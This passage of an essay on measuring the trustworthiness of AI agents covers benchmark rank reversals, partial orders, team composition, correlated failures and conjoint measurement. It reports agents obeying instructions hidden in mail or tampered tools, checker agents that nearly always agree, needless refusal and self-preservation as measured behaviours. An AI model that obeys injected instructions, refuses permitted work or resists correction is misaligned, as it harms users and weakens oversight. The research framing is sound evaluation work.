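Alternatively, an expert or a judge model can look at the work of two agents and say which should be relied on more. Forcing the judge to choose makes the relation complete, although even a judge with no real view has to pick one. Whether the relation is also transitive has to be tested. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judge models compare answers from three models at a time and looked for cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The judges assessed how well the answers followed instructions, not how trustworthy the models were, but the same method would work for trustworthiness. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on about 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on about 8% when they were close. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo,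 the figure was 21–23%, however far apart the models were.

The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the preferences over all the instructions. At that level, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models contained no cycle at all. This suggests that the cycles came mostly from noise and bias in the judge. Both judges are now several generations old, but *Who can we trust?* (2026) still describes cycles as a pervasive problem with judge models. (Cycles can also arise when someone combines several metrics by majority vote, as *Beyond Arrow* (2026) discusses.)

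The third way is to offer people two agents and see which one they give the task to. This measures trust directly and trustworthiness only indirectly, so its accuracy as a measure of trustworthiness depends on how well informed the people are. Sensible people can also choose in cycles. Suppose A fails on 1% of tasks, B on 3% and C on 5%, and that A is the slowest and C the fastest. A user who ignores differences in failure rate of two percentage points or less, and then goes by speed, will choose B over A and C over B. But offered A and C, the same user will choose A, because a difference of four points is too large to ignore.

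### How the order reverses with the task

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 12 models on four benchmarks. One benchmark, AgentHarm, tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. Another, AgentDojo, tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. The table gives two models' scores for unsafe behaviour, from 0 to 1, where lower is safer.

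| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Grok 4.20 | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful requests (AgentHarm) | 0.06 | 0.74 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Ignore hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | 1.00 | 0.40 | Grok 4.20 |

On these figures, Claude Opus 4.6 deserves more trust with requests from strangers, and Grok 4.20 deserves more with reading incoming mail. Averaging the two results would give an overall ranking, but the ranking would depend on the weights. With equal weights, Claude Opus 4.6 comes out safer, scoring 0.53 to Grok 4.20's 0.57. If AgentHarm gets a weight of 0.45 and AgentDojo 0.55, the scores become 0.58 and 0.55, and Grok 4.20 comes out safer. The test results are no reason to prefer either pair of weights.

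Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Across all 12 models and four benchmarks, it was 0.10, whereas four random rankings would score about 0.25 on average. The benchmarks therefore showed no sign of a common order, although a weak one could go undetected with only 12 models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 1.00 on AgentDojo, so that benchmark could not separate them.

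*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares 18 models on AgentHarm and two other agent benchmarks and also finds that the benchmarks rank them differently. The strongest correlation it reports, 0.72 over 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97), is between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. Both measures depend on whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so a ranking may hold across tests of similar behaviour.

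Even when the task is only to refuse harmful requests, a model's performance can vary widely by topic. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 complied with 44% of the requests overall, but the rate ranged from 8% for requests about trafficking to 93% for those about surveillance.

The order can also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that may split up a task or check the model's work. A ranking of models may therefore not hold for the agents built from them. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. One scaffold divides a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers. On the same questions about sycophancy, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change across all the models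 was only 0.4 points, which hides both of these shifts. The two shifts may be partly due to the scaffold dropping the multiple-choice options from the questions it passes on.

### Incomparable, unknown or unlucky

When tests don't show which of two agents is more trustworthy, it may be because neither is more trustworthy than the other, because there were too few tests, or because one agent was lucky.

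Genuine incomparability also occurs with other properties. *Multidimensional Properties* (Michels, 2025) discusses virtue, beauty and health, which people can have in different ways and to different degrees. For example, someone with asthma and someone with a bad back may both be less healthy than an athlete, although neither is healthier than the other. Philosophers disagree about whether such properties form a special kind, and Michels argues that more familiar notions can account for them.

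Incomparable agents are not equally trustworthy, so giving them the same score doesn't solve the problem. If Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 were equally trustworthy, any improvement to one would put it ahead of the other. But if Anthropic cut Claude Opus 4.6's AgentHarm score from 0.06 to 0.05, the new version would dominate the old one and still not dominate Grok 4.20.

To show that two agents are incomparable, we need good evidence that each beats the other at something. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) applies a similar idea to the steps of a procedure, measuring how many of the pairs of steps with no fixed order appear in both orders in the data. There is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 are incomparable, since the two gaps between them are 0.68 and 0.60. The study used 50 tests per model on each benchmark it ran itself, and chance would rarely produce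 a gap of more than about 0.2 with samples of that size.

In the results of Qi and colleagues, GLM-5 and Llama-3.1-8B were the pair in which neither system dominated the other, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B's only advantage was on robustness, where it passed all 20 scenarios and GLM-5 passed 18. If the two were equally robust, two failures would both fall to the same system about half the time. GLM-5's leads of three scenarios on safety and four on social-ethical alignment could also be luck. If GLM-5 had passed the two robustness scenarios it failed, it would have dominated all 12 other systems.

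*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a similar case. In one set of six scenarios, a model was safer than the other two models in three scenarios, by 3.3 to 40 percentage points, and slightly less safe in two, by 2.5 to 2.8 points. Strictly, these results rule out dominance, but the last two gaps are small enough that they may disappear in a repeat test.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured random variation by sending the same questions to the same models more than once. On the benchmark Do-Not-Answer, the typical model's result changed on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it changed on 25%, partly because the automatic judge is sensitive to small differences in wording. One model's TruthfulQA results differed on 33.6% of items from its results two months earlier. This was far more than random variation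 would explain, so the developer or host had probably changed the system offered under that model's name.

Some disagreement between safety benchmarks comes from their scoring methods rather than chance. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) scored answers to the prompts from five benchmarks, using all five scoring methods on every answer. They collected each answer from the 13 models once and reused it, so differences between scorers could not come from variation in the answers. Changing the scorer tended to move a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), although the researchers call this comparison suggestive.

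The rankings varied least at the top and bottom. Gemma-2-9B-IT was always among the three safest models, and two models that had been altered to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. A model adapted for finance moved across nine places. Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The benchmarks' rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. More runs would not settle the order for privacy, because the benchmarks define privacy violations differently.

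To tell these cases apart, evaluators can repeat tests to reduce the effect of luck, add situations to fill gaps in coverage, and define safe behaviour more clearly where scorers disagree. If each agent still does better than the other in some situations, the two are incomparable.

### One order or several?

Reversals between a few benchmarks might be exceptions to a general tendency. The study of eight safety benchmarks by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues offers a way to look for such a tendency. Their main analysis covered the 134 of their 192 chat models that had a valid score on every item. The researchers fitted a latent-trait model to each benchmark separately, which gave each chat model eight estimated abilities. They then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying factors that could explain the correlations between the eight abilities.

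One factor explained only 47% of the variance, compared with 69% for two factors and 77% for three, and the one-factor model fitted the correlations badly. If all the benchmarks ranked the models in much the same way, one factor would explain most of the variance.

The individual correlations show why. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusal, correlated at 0.89 with each other but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for needless refusal. Models that scored well on the first two therefore tended to refuse needlessly more often. The truthfulness factor correlated at 0.01 with the factor for strictness of refusal, so a model's strictness barely predicts its truthfulness. The third factor, the handling of harm that depends on context, was related to strictness (0.65) but distinct from it.

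These results make a simple average hard to interpret. Suppose a strict model scores 95 on HarmBench, 95 on SORRY-Bench and 20 on OR-Bench-Hard, while a lenient model scores 60, 60 and 90. Both average 70, although they behave very differently. In the actual data, the mean of the three correlations between these benchmarks was −0.18. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 well-chosen items could reproduce the ranking given by the full average, and found a rank correlation of 0.79. They then reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score on any of the three meant a stricter model. The mean correlation between benchmarks rose to 0.78, and the rank correlation rose to 0.96.

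Reversing one benchmark thus produced a much more coherent ranking, but it ranks agents by strictness. An agent that refused every request would come first, and nobody would call it the most trustworthy, because an agent can be too strict. A set of tests can therefore rank agents very consistently without ranking them by trustworthiness.

The study had 134 test-takers, far fewer than psychologists usually have, and some statistical criteria indicated two factors while others indicated three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there is more than one. They named the factors according to which benchmarks went together, and they have not shown that the factors predict behaviour in real use. The percentages also depend on the choice of benchmarks, five of which test refusal of harmful requests.

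Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion and argue that there is a general alignment factor. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty under pressure and acceptance of correction, and had a judge model score each response from 1 to 5. They found that 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and that a single component explained 60.2% of the variance, while the next explained only 7.8%. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that correlated negatively with the general factor, and only slightly.

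The scoring may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Petrova and Burden give the top mark only to responses that are both appropriate and helpful, so a model that refuses needlessly can lose marks within a scenario. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used benchmarks that test harmful compliance and needless refusal separately. Using one judge for all 37 behaviours may also have made the scores more alike.

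Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they had fewer models than behaviours, which makes the general factor less certain. They add that the behaviours might correlate only because developers train for them together. The factor also correlated at 0.72 with a measure of overall capability, so it may partly reflect how capable a model is.

Even if the general factor is real, it doesn't put models in a single order. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 32% of pairs of models will change places between two behaviours with that correlation. Some pairs also change places depending on how the scores are summarised. Grok 4.1 passed slightly more scenarios than Kimi K2 (66.7% against 66.6%), but Kimi K2 had the higher average score (3.81 against 3.72). A general factor makes it reasonable to guess that a model which is honest under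 pressure will also accept correction, but the better model overall may still be worse for a given job.

### When a partial order is enough

People who choose agents rarely need to rank all of them. A partial order such as dominance, which is transitive but leaves some pairs unordered, can settle many decisions. In Qi and colleagues' results, GLM-5 or Llama-3.1-8B dominates each of the other 11 systems. If the pass rates are accurate, a buyer who cares about the five properties can discard those 11 without deciding which properties matter most. A company that only wants to exclude the least safe models can use the stable ends of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings and ignore the unstable middle.

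A buyer can also rank agents for one particular use. Someone who needs an agent only to summarize incoming mail has a reason to prefer Grok 4.20 to Claude Opus 4.6, however the two rank overall. But the buyer has to describe the use precisely, including the scaffold. If the mail assistant also takes requests from staff, some of whom might ask for something harmful, both rows of the table matter again, and the buyer has to decide how much weight to give each. Gringras therefore proposes that developers publish a grid of safety rates, with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each way of deploying the model, without a composite score.

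Gringras also estimated how reliably a composite of the four benchmarks would separate the models if the benchmarks and scaffolds changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The data are compatible with both an almost useless composite and a very good one, so the composite is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy a model.

People sometimes have to choose between agents that no test can rank. A hospital choosing between two such agents can rank them by deciding which failures it most wants to avoid. That ranking depends on the hospital's priorities, so another hospital could reasonably choose the other agent on the same evidence.

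In a partial order, agents can always be scored so that each gets a higher score than any agent it dominates, for example by adding up the five pass rates. But a higher total doesn't imply dominance, since GLM-5 has a higher total than Llama-3.1-8B without dominating it. Only the full list of five rates represents dominance exactly. Someone who sees only the two totals can conclude that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't dominate GLM-5, but not that GLM-5 is more trustworthy.

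## Does trustworthiness add up?

Even a complete ranking of agents wouldn't show that one is twice as trustworthy as another. We can say that one rod is twice as long as another because laying rods end to end satisfies the axioms of extensive measurement. Three operations might allow such comparisons between agents: having two agents work together, giving one agent several tasks in succession, and pooling the failures of different agents.

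### Two agents working together

Let a ∘ b be a team made up of agents a and b. Positivity then requires two copies of an agent to be more trustworthy than one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four team designs on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. On PlanCraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the best team design and 17.0% for the worst, in which agents worked separately and a final step only joined their outputs. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinating agent did better than single agents, succeeding 63.1% of the time against 34.9%.

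Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so each member of a team had fewer turns than an agent working alone. Teams with a larger budget might have done better. But much of the teams' work on PlanCraft was pointless. One agent would look up a recipe and another would check an inventory that all of them could already see.

Luce and Suppes describe another operation, averaging, in which combining a thing with itself leaves its value unchanged and the value of a pair falls between the values of its members. Teams of agents don't fit that pattern either, since they did much worse than single agents on one benchmark and much better on another.

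Order can also matter when agents are combined, unlike when numbers are added. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) put three small models in a chain where each could see part of the earlier work. In the order LLaMA, Smol, Qwen, they scored 78% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Swapping the last two cut the score to 48%, perhaps because Smol, the smallest model, now answered last.

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had four agents take turns deciding on 5,760 invented credit applications. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, and the researchers tried all 24 orders. With a small model in every role, the approval rate ranged from 67% to above 95% depending on the order, and was lowest when the risk manager went first. When the agents voted separately instead, order had no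 effect, but the small model that combined their votes approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit.

Measurement is still possible without some of its axioms. Luce and Suppes report that Michael Cohen and Louis Narens showed in 1979 that if we drop associativity and keep the other conditions, the numbers no longer add, but they still form a ratio scale. For teams of agents, we would have to drop positivity too, because teams also violate it.

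### One agent, several tasks

The second operation joins tasks instead of agents. Here a ∘ b means that an agent does task a and then task b, and succeeds only if it gets both right. The quantity is each task's risk of failure for that agent. Positivity is plausible, since two tasks that the agent could fail are normally riskier than one. For the risks to add, though, a task must carry the same risk wherever it comes in the sequence, just as a rod has the same length whether it is laid in a row with others or measured on its own.

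Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that something close to this held for agents doing software and research tasks set by METR, a research organisation. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the work would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes half the time. METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

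In 2026 Ord withdrew the idea after concluding that an agent's risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve of success against task length can't establish this either. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for a hard one. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, it would complete only 49% of the two-hour tasks (70% squared), so the risk seems to fall with time even though it is constant within each task.

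Zhao therefore tested whether a step carries the same risk inside a longer task. The model Qwen3-8B had to work through a chain of small calculations, multiplying each result by one number and adding another. It attempted 100 problems eight times each at two lengths, and the 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three further experiments, one of them on a model from another developer, also found that steps carried more risk in a longer task. Much of the added risk came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

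Separate tasks can also affect each other. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, took questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several in one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when it was given ten graduate-level science questions at once. Models tended to reason less about every question when they had more to answer. A question in a group of ten typically got about 29% of the reasoning it got alone, and the questions that needed the most reasoning were affected most.

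An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers and found that the model then made more errors. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. An operator can avoid some of these problems by starting a new session for each task, unless the agent needs to remember what it did before.

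### From pooled failures to a sum

If agent A fails at 3 of 100 tasks and agent B fails at 4 of another 100, their pooled record contains 7 failures. Pooling satisfies the axioms that teams of agents violated, because the order of pooling makes no difference and adding a failure always increases the total. But the total measures a set of failures rather than an agent, and a busy agent will accumulate more failures than an idle one. Dividing by the number of tasks corrects for this, but failure rates don't add. The two agents' rates of 3% and 4% pool to 3.5%, not 7%.

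Pooling becomes more useful when two agents contribute to the same job and either can spoil it. We then want the share of jobs that at least one of them spoils. Luce and Suppes point out that probabilities add only for events that can't happen together. If the two failures are independent, with probabilities P and Q, the chance of at least one is P + Q − PQ. The chance of neither is (1 − P)(1 − Q), and taking its logarithm turns this product into a sum.

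To see how, take a job with two steps, which one agent or two might carry out. Let r₁ and r₂ be the reliabilities of the steps, meaning their probabilities of success. If both steps must succeed and their failures are independent, the reliability of the whole job is r₁ × r₂. Now define the unreliability of a step as

u = −ln r.

The unreliability of the job is u₁ + u₂, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the reliabilities are 0.99 and 0.98, the job succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. The unreliabilities are 0.01005 and 0.02020, and they add up to 0.03025, which is −ln 0.9702.

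This is the best case for adding up anything like trustworthiness. The order and grouping of the steps make no difference, and every fallible step makes the job less reliable. Enough repetitions of any fallible step, however good, are together less reliable than any given step that sometimes succeeds. Zero represents a step that never fails, so only the unit is arbitrary, and it depends on the base of the logarithm.

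"Twice as unreliable" now has a meaning that anyone can check. A step with a reliability of 0.9801 is twice as unreliable as one with 0.99, because two of the 0.99 steps in a row succeed exactly as often as one 0.9801 step. Unreliability is almost the same as the failure rate when risks are small, but the two differ when risks are large. For example, a step with a reliability of 0.25 is twice as unreliable as one with 0.5, although its failure rate is 75% rather than 50%. If the scores of 80 and 40 for agents A and B were success rates on the same step, B would be about 4.1 times as unreliable as A.

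Small differences in per-step reliability matter a great deal in long jobs. Sinha and colleagues derive a formula from the same assumptions. It gives an agent with a reliability of 0.99 per step an even chance of completing about 69 steps, which rises to about 693 steps at 0.999.

### When failures coincide

Independence is a strong assumption, and the result changes a good deal without it. The table gives the probability of success for two agents, each with a reliability of 0.99, when both must succeed and when only one must. One success is enough, for example, when a second agent checks the first one's work and an error gets through only if both miss it.

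| How the two agents' failures overlap | Both must succeed | One success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 0.98 | 1 |
| Independently | 0.9801 | 0.9999 |
| Always on the same inputs | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the agents always fail on the same inputs, adding their unreliabilities gives 0.0201, but the pair's true unreliability is 0.01005. The second agent adds no unreliability, so positivity fails. This overlap is an advantage when both agents must succeed, but it removes the whole benefit of using the second agent as a safeguard.

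The safeguard also needs a different scale. If failures are independent and one success is enough, the failure probabilities multiply, so the quantity that adds is −ln(1 − r). On this scale, an agent with a reliability of 0.99 is twice as reliable as one with 0.9, because two of the weaker agents together fail 1% of the time. On the scale for jobs where every step must succeed, the weaker agent is about 10.5 times as unreliable as the stronger. Both ratios are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the job needs one success or all of them.

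A more reliable agent can even be a worse safeguard, which violates monotonicity. Suppose agent c fails on 10% of inputs. Agent a fails on 5% of inputs, and c fails on all of those too. Agent b fails on 8%, but c fails on none of those. Agent a is more reliable than b, but a and c both fail on 5% of inputs, while b and c never fail on the same input.

For two agents there is an exact formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both fail as

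p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With failure rates of 10% and 5%, both agents fail on 0.5% of inputs if they are independent, and on up to 5% if they overlap as much as possible. Modest correlations matter most for good agents. If two agents each fail 1% of the time and ρ is 0.26, they fail together on about 0.27% of inputs, or 27 times as often as independent agents would.

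A correlation of 0.26 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same true and false claims. In one analysis, based on the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. But choosing a checker from another family made little difference to how often both models accepted the same false claim (8.9%, against 9.8% for the same family), and a second method of analysis gave a slight difference in the other direction. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from the same family.

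With more than two agents, even the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the agents fail together. Suppose three agents face four equally common kinds of input. In the first case, all three fail on the first kind, and each fails alone on one of the others. In the second case, none fails on the first kind, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both cases, each agent fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as if the agents were independent. But all three fail together on a quarter of inputs in the first case and never in the second.

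Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that this gap matters in practice. All 67 models that Chen tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3%. The 95% interval for the observed rate, 3.0% to 8.1%, excludes that prediction, even though 17 is a small number. Because no model solved those 17 problems, neither voting nor picking the best model for each problem could have scored above 94.8%.

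Engineers call it common-cause failure when a single cause makes several parts fail at once. For agents, the cause might be a confusing question, a gap in the data that all the models learned from, or a shared tool. Two agents that check each other's flight prices will both be wrong if an attacker has tampered with the search tool they both use.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much redundancy a panel of models provides. Nine judge models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. People disagreed on some of the items, so the "right" answer was sometimes doubtful,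 but Kohli estimates that the items' difficulty explains only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

Kohli also calculates how many independent votes k judges are worth, using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. This violates the Archimedean condition, because no number of such judges is worth three independent ones.

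Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

Agents that see each other's work can also change each other's reliability, so figures from testing them separately no longer apply. In Bajaj and colleagues' chains of large models, later agents agreed with earlier ones more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. All the agents in a chain ran on the same model, which makes agreement more likely, but a checker that nearly always agrees is a weak safeguard, however well it performs alone. The wording of a handover also mattered. When an earlier agent called a risk "slightly elevated but acceptable", the risk manager tended to treat it as a warning, and such hedged language raised denials by 23% compared with neutral descriptions of the same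 data. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that people who combine agents have to test the whole system, even if every agent in it is safe alone.

### What reliability leaves out

If failures are independent, unreliability is as well founded a quantity as length, but it covers only part of trustworthiness. A misspelt name and a leaked customer database each count as one failure, so unreliability has to be combined with some measure of harm. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure, including whether a needless refusal does.

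Two agents with the same reliability of 0.99, and so the same unreliability of 0.01005, can also deserve different amounts of reliance. One might report that it is stuck whenever it fails, so that its user can step in, while the other invents a plausible answer and the user may not find out until it is too late.

Reliability also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose an agent handles ordinary email correctly 99% of the time but obeys every hidden instruction from an attacker. If one message in a thousand contains such an instruction, the agent's reliability is about 0.989. If half the messages do, its reliability is 0.495 and its failure rate is about 46 times as high, although the agent hasn't changed.

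## Can equal steps of trustworthiness be found without adding?

A 20-kilogram child sitting 2 metres from the pivot of a see-saw balances a 40-kilogram child sitting 1 metre from it. Someone who can see only which end sinks can still work out how much extra distance makes up for a given difference in weight. Luce and Suppes trace this idea to Archimedes, whose axioms for unequal balances they describe as perhaps the first partial theory of conjoint measurement.

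Additive conjoint measurement turns such trade-offs into numbers. It requires two factors that contribute separately to an ordered outcome, but it doesn't require a way of joining things end to end, so it might work for agents even though teams of agents violate the axioms for joining. The economist Gérard Debreu published the first version in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), using a result by G. Thomsen about three families of parallel lines. In 1964, Luce and Tukey independently proved an algebraic version, which turned out to include Debreu's as a special case.

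For AI agents, one factor could be the agent and the other the situation it faces, such as an email with a hidden instruction. The outcome is the percentage of runs in which the agent behaves acceptably. Only the order of these percentages matters. 75% is higher than 60%, but the theory doesn't assume that this 15-point gap equals any other 15-point gap.

### The conditions and the theorem

Write (a, x) ≿ (b, y) if agent a in situation x behaves acceptably at least as often as agent b in situation y. The two situations can differ, so we might compare a careless agent on an easy job with a careful agent on a hard one. The conditions are:

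- **Weak order.** The relation ≿ is transitive and complete. Observed rates always meet this condition because they are numbers.
- **State independence**, or single cancellation. If a does at least as well as b in one situation, it does at least as well in every situation. Likewise, if one agent does at least as well in x as in y, so does every agent.
- **Double cancellation.** If (b, x) ≿ (a, y) and (c, y) ≿ (b, z), then (c, x) ≿ (a, z).
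- **Solvability.** For any agent a and any situations x and y, some agent does exactly as well in y as a does in x. The same holds with agents and situations exchanged.
- **Archimedean condition.** No gap between two agents is infinitely large compared with another, so enough equal steps, however small, will cover any gap.

If single cancellation holds, no two agents' lines cross when we plot each agent's rate across the situations. Luce and Suppes point out that this isn't enough for an additive scale. For an additive scale, we must also be able to make the lines straight and parallel by stretching the axes, and some sets of lines that don't cross can't be made parallel this way.

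Double cancellation gets its name from a short calculation. Suppose each agent has a value f and each situation a value g, and the order of the rates matches the order of the sums f + g. The two premises of double cancellation then become

f(b) + g(x) ≥ f(a) + g(y) and f(c) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(z).

If we add the two inequalities, f(b) and g(y) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving f(c) + g(x) ≥ f(a) + g(z), which is the conclusion. Any table that fits an additive rule must therefore satisfy double cancellation.

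The theorem runs in the other direction. If all the conditions hold, there are functions f and g such that

(a, x) ≿ (b, y) exactly when f(a) + g(x) ≥ f(b) + g(y).

We can change f and g only by multiplying both by the same positive number and adding a constant to each, so they are interval scales with a shared unit. We could meaningfully say that the gap between agents b and c is twice the gap between a and b, or that it equals the gap between two situations, but not that c is twice as trustworthy as a, because the zero is arbitrary. Luce and Suppes note that a multiplicative version works equally well, but it doesn't make ratios between agents meaningful either, because we may square every value, which turns a ratio of 2 into a ratio of 4.

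### How trade-offs give equal steps

To find equal steps, a tester picks two situations and uses the difference between them to measure each step. The table gives invented rates of acceptable conduct for three agents.

| | Hard situation | Easy situation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 50% | 60% |
| Agent Q | 60% | 75% |
| Agent R | 75% | 82% |

Agent Q does as well in the hard situation as agent P does in the easy one (60%), so replacing P with Q exactly offsets the move from the easy situation to the hard one. Agent R does as well in the hard situation as Q does in the easy one (75%), so replacing Q with R offsets the same move. The steps from P to Q and from Q to R are therefore equal.

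We could not have learned this from the percentages alone. In the hard situation, the first step is 10 points and the second is 15, while in the easy situation they are 15 and 7. The tester could then look for an agent that scores 82% in the hard situation, and so build a standard sequence, like the centimetre marks on a ruler. Solvability guarantees that the next agent exists. Without double cancellation, the steps from P to Q and from Q to R might be equal by this ruler but unequal by one made from another pair of situations.

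### A table that one score spoils

Real agents rarely match as neatly as P, Q and R, but a table can be tested for double cancellation without any exact matches. Suppose three other agents have these rates of acceptable conduct, in per cent:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Agent 2 | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| Agent 3 | 70 | 90 | 95 |

In the table, agent 3 does better than agent 2 and agent 2 does better than agent 1 in every situation, and every agent does best in situation 3 and worst in situation 1, so single cancellation holds.

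Double cancellation fails. Agent 2 in situation 1 does better than agent 1 in situation 2 (65 against 60), and agent 3 in situation 2 does better than agent 2 in situation 3 (90 against 85). The condition then requires agent 3 in situation 1 to do at least as well as agent 1 in situation 3, but agent 3 scores 70 and agent 1 scores 80.

In the first comparison, the step from agent 1 to agent 2 outweighs the step from situation 1 to situation 2. In the second, the step from agent 2 to agent 3 outweighs the step from situation 2 to situation 3. The two agent steps together should therefore outweigh the two situation steps together. But in the third comparison the situation steps outweigh the agent steps, so no fixed step sizes can fit all three.

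Taking logarithms of the scores, squaring them or applying any other order-preserving change cannot repair the table. The argument depends only on which of two scores is larger, and these changes don't affect that.

Changing the 70 to any score between 80 and 90 removes the problem. With 82, for instance, we can give the agents the values 0, 3 and 8 and the situations the values 0, 2 and 6. The sums are:

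| | Situation 1 (0) | Situation 2 (2) | Situation 3 (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (0) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent 2 (3) | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Agent 3 (8) | 8 | 10 | 14 |

From lowest to highest, the nine sums are in the same order as the nine scores: 50, 60, 65, 75, 80, 82, 85, 90 and 95.

On these values, the step from agent 2 to agent 3 is 5/3 the size of the step from agent 1 to agent 2. But other values fit equally well. If the agents have the values 0, 3 and 22 and the situations 0, 2 and 20, the sums are still in the right order, but the second step is more than six times the first. The uniqueness part of the theorem relies on solvability, which a table of three agents and three situations doesn't satisfy. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* treats the uniqueness of finite tables as a separate problem.

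The table does show that the step from agent 2 to agent 3 is larger than the step from agent 1 to agent 2. Agent 3 in situation 2 beats agent 2 in situation 3 (90 against 85), so the step from agent 2 to agent 3 is larger than the step from situation 2 to situation 3. Agent 1 in situation 3 beats agent 2 in situation 2 (80 against 75), so that situation step is larger than the step from agent 1 to agent 2. The table therefore ranks the steps between agents as well as the agents themselves, but it doesn't give an interval scale, because the ratio of the larger agent step to the smaller could be any number above 1.

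### What a real test would take

Measured rates are noisy, and a violation depends on three comparisons at once. If each score in the first table came from 100 runs, agent 2's lead of 65 to 60 would be weak evidence, because even if those were the true rates, chance would reverse the measured order nearly a quarter of the time. Each of the two scores would need about 750 runs for the five-point gap to equal two standard errors. Using that many runs for every cell would bring the table's total to about 6,750 runs.

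Agents have one advantage over people as test subjects, because a tester can restart an agent with no memory of earlier runs and observe its rate in a single situation directly. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) point out in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that nobody can answer the same test question many times as if each time were the first. They therefore had to pool people with the same total score, and used the Rasch model, a probabilistic relative of additive conjoint measurement, to justify this.

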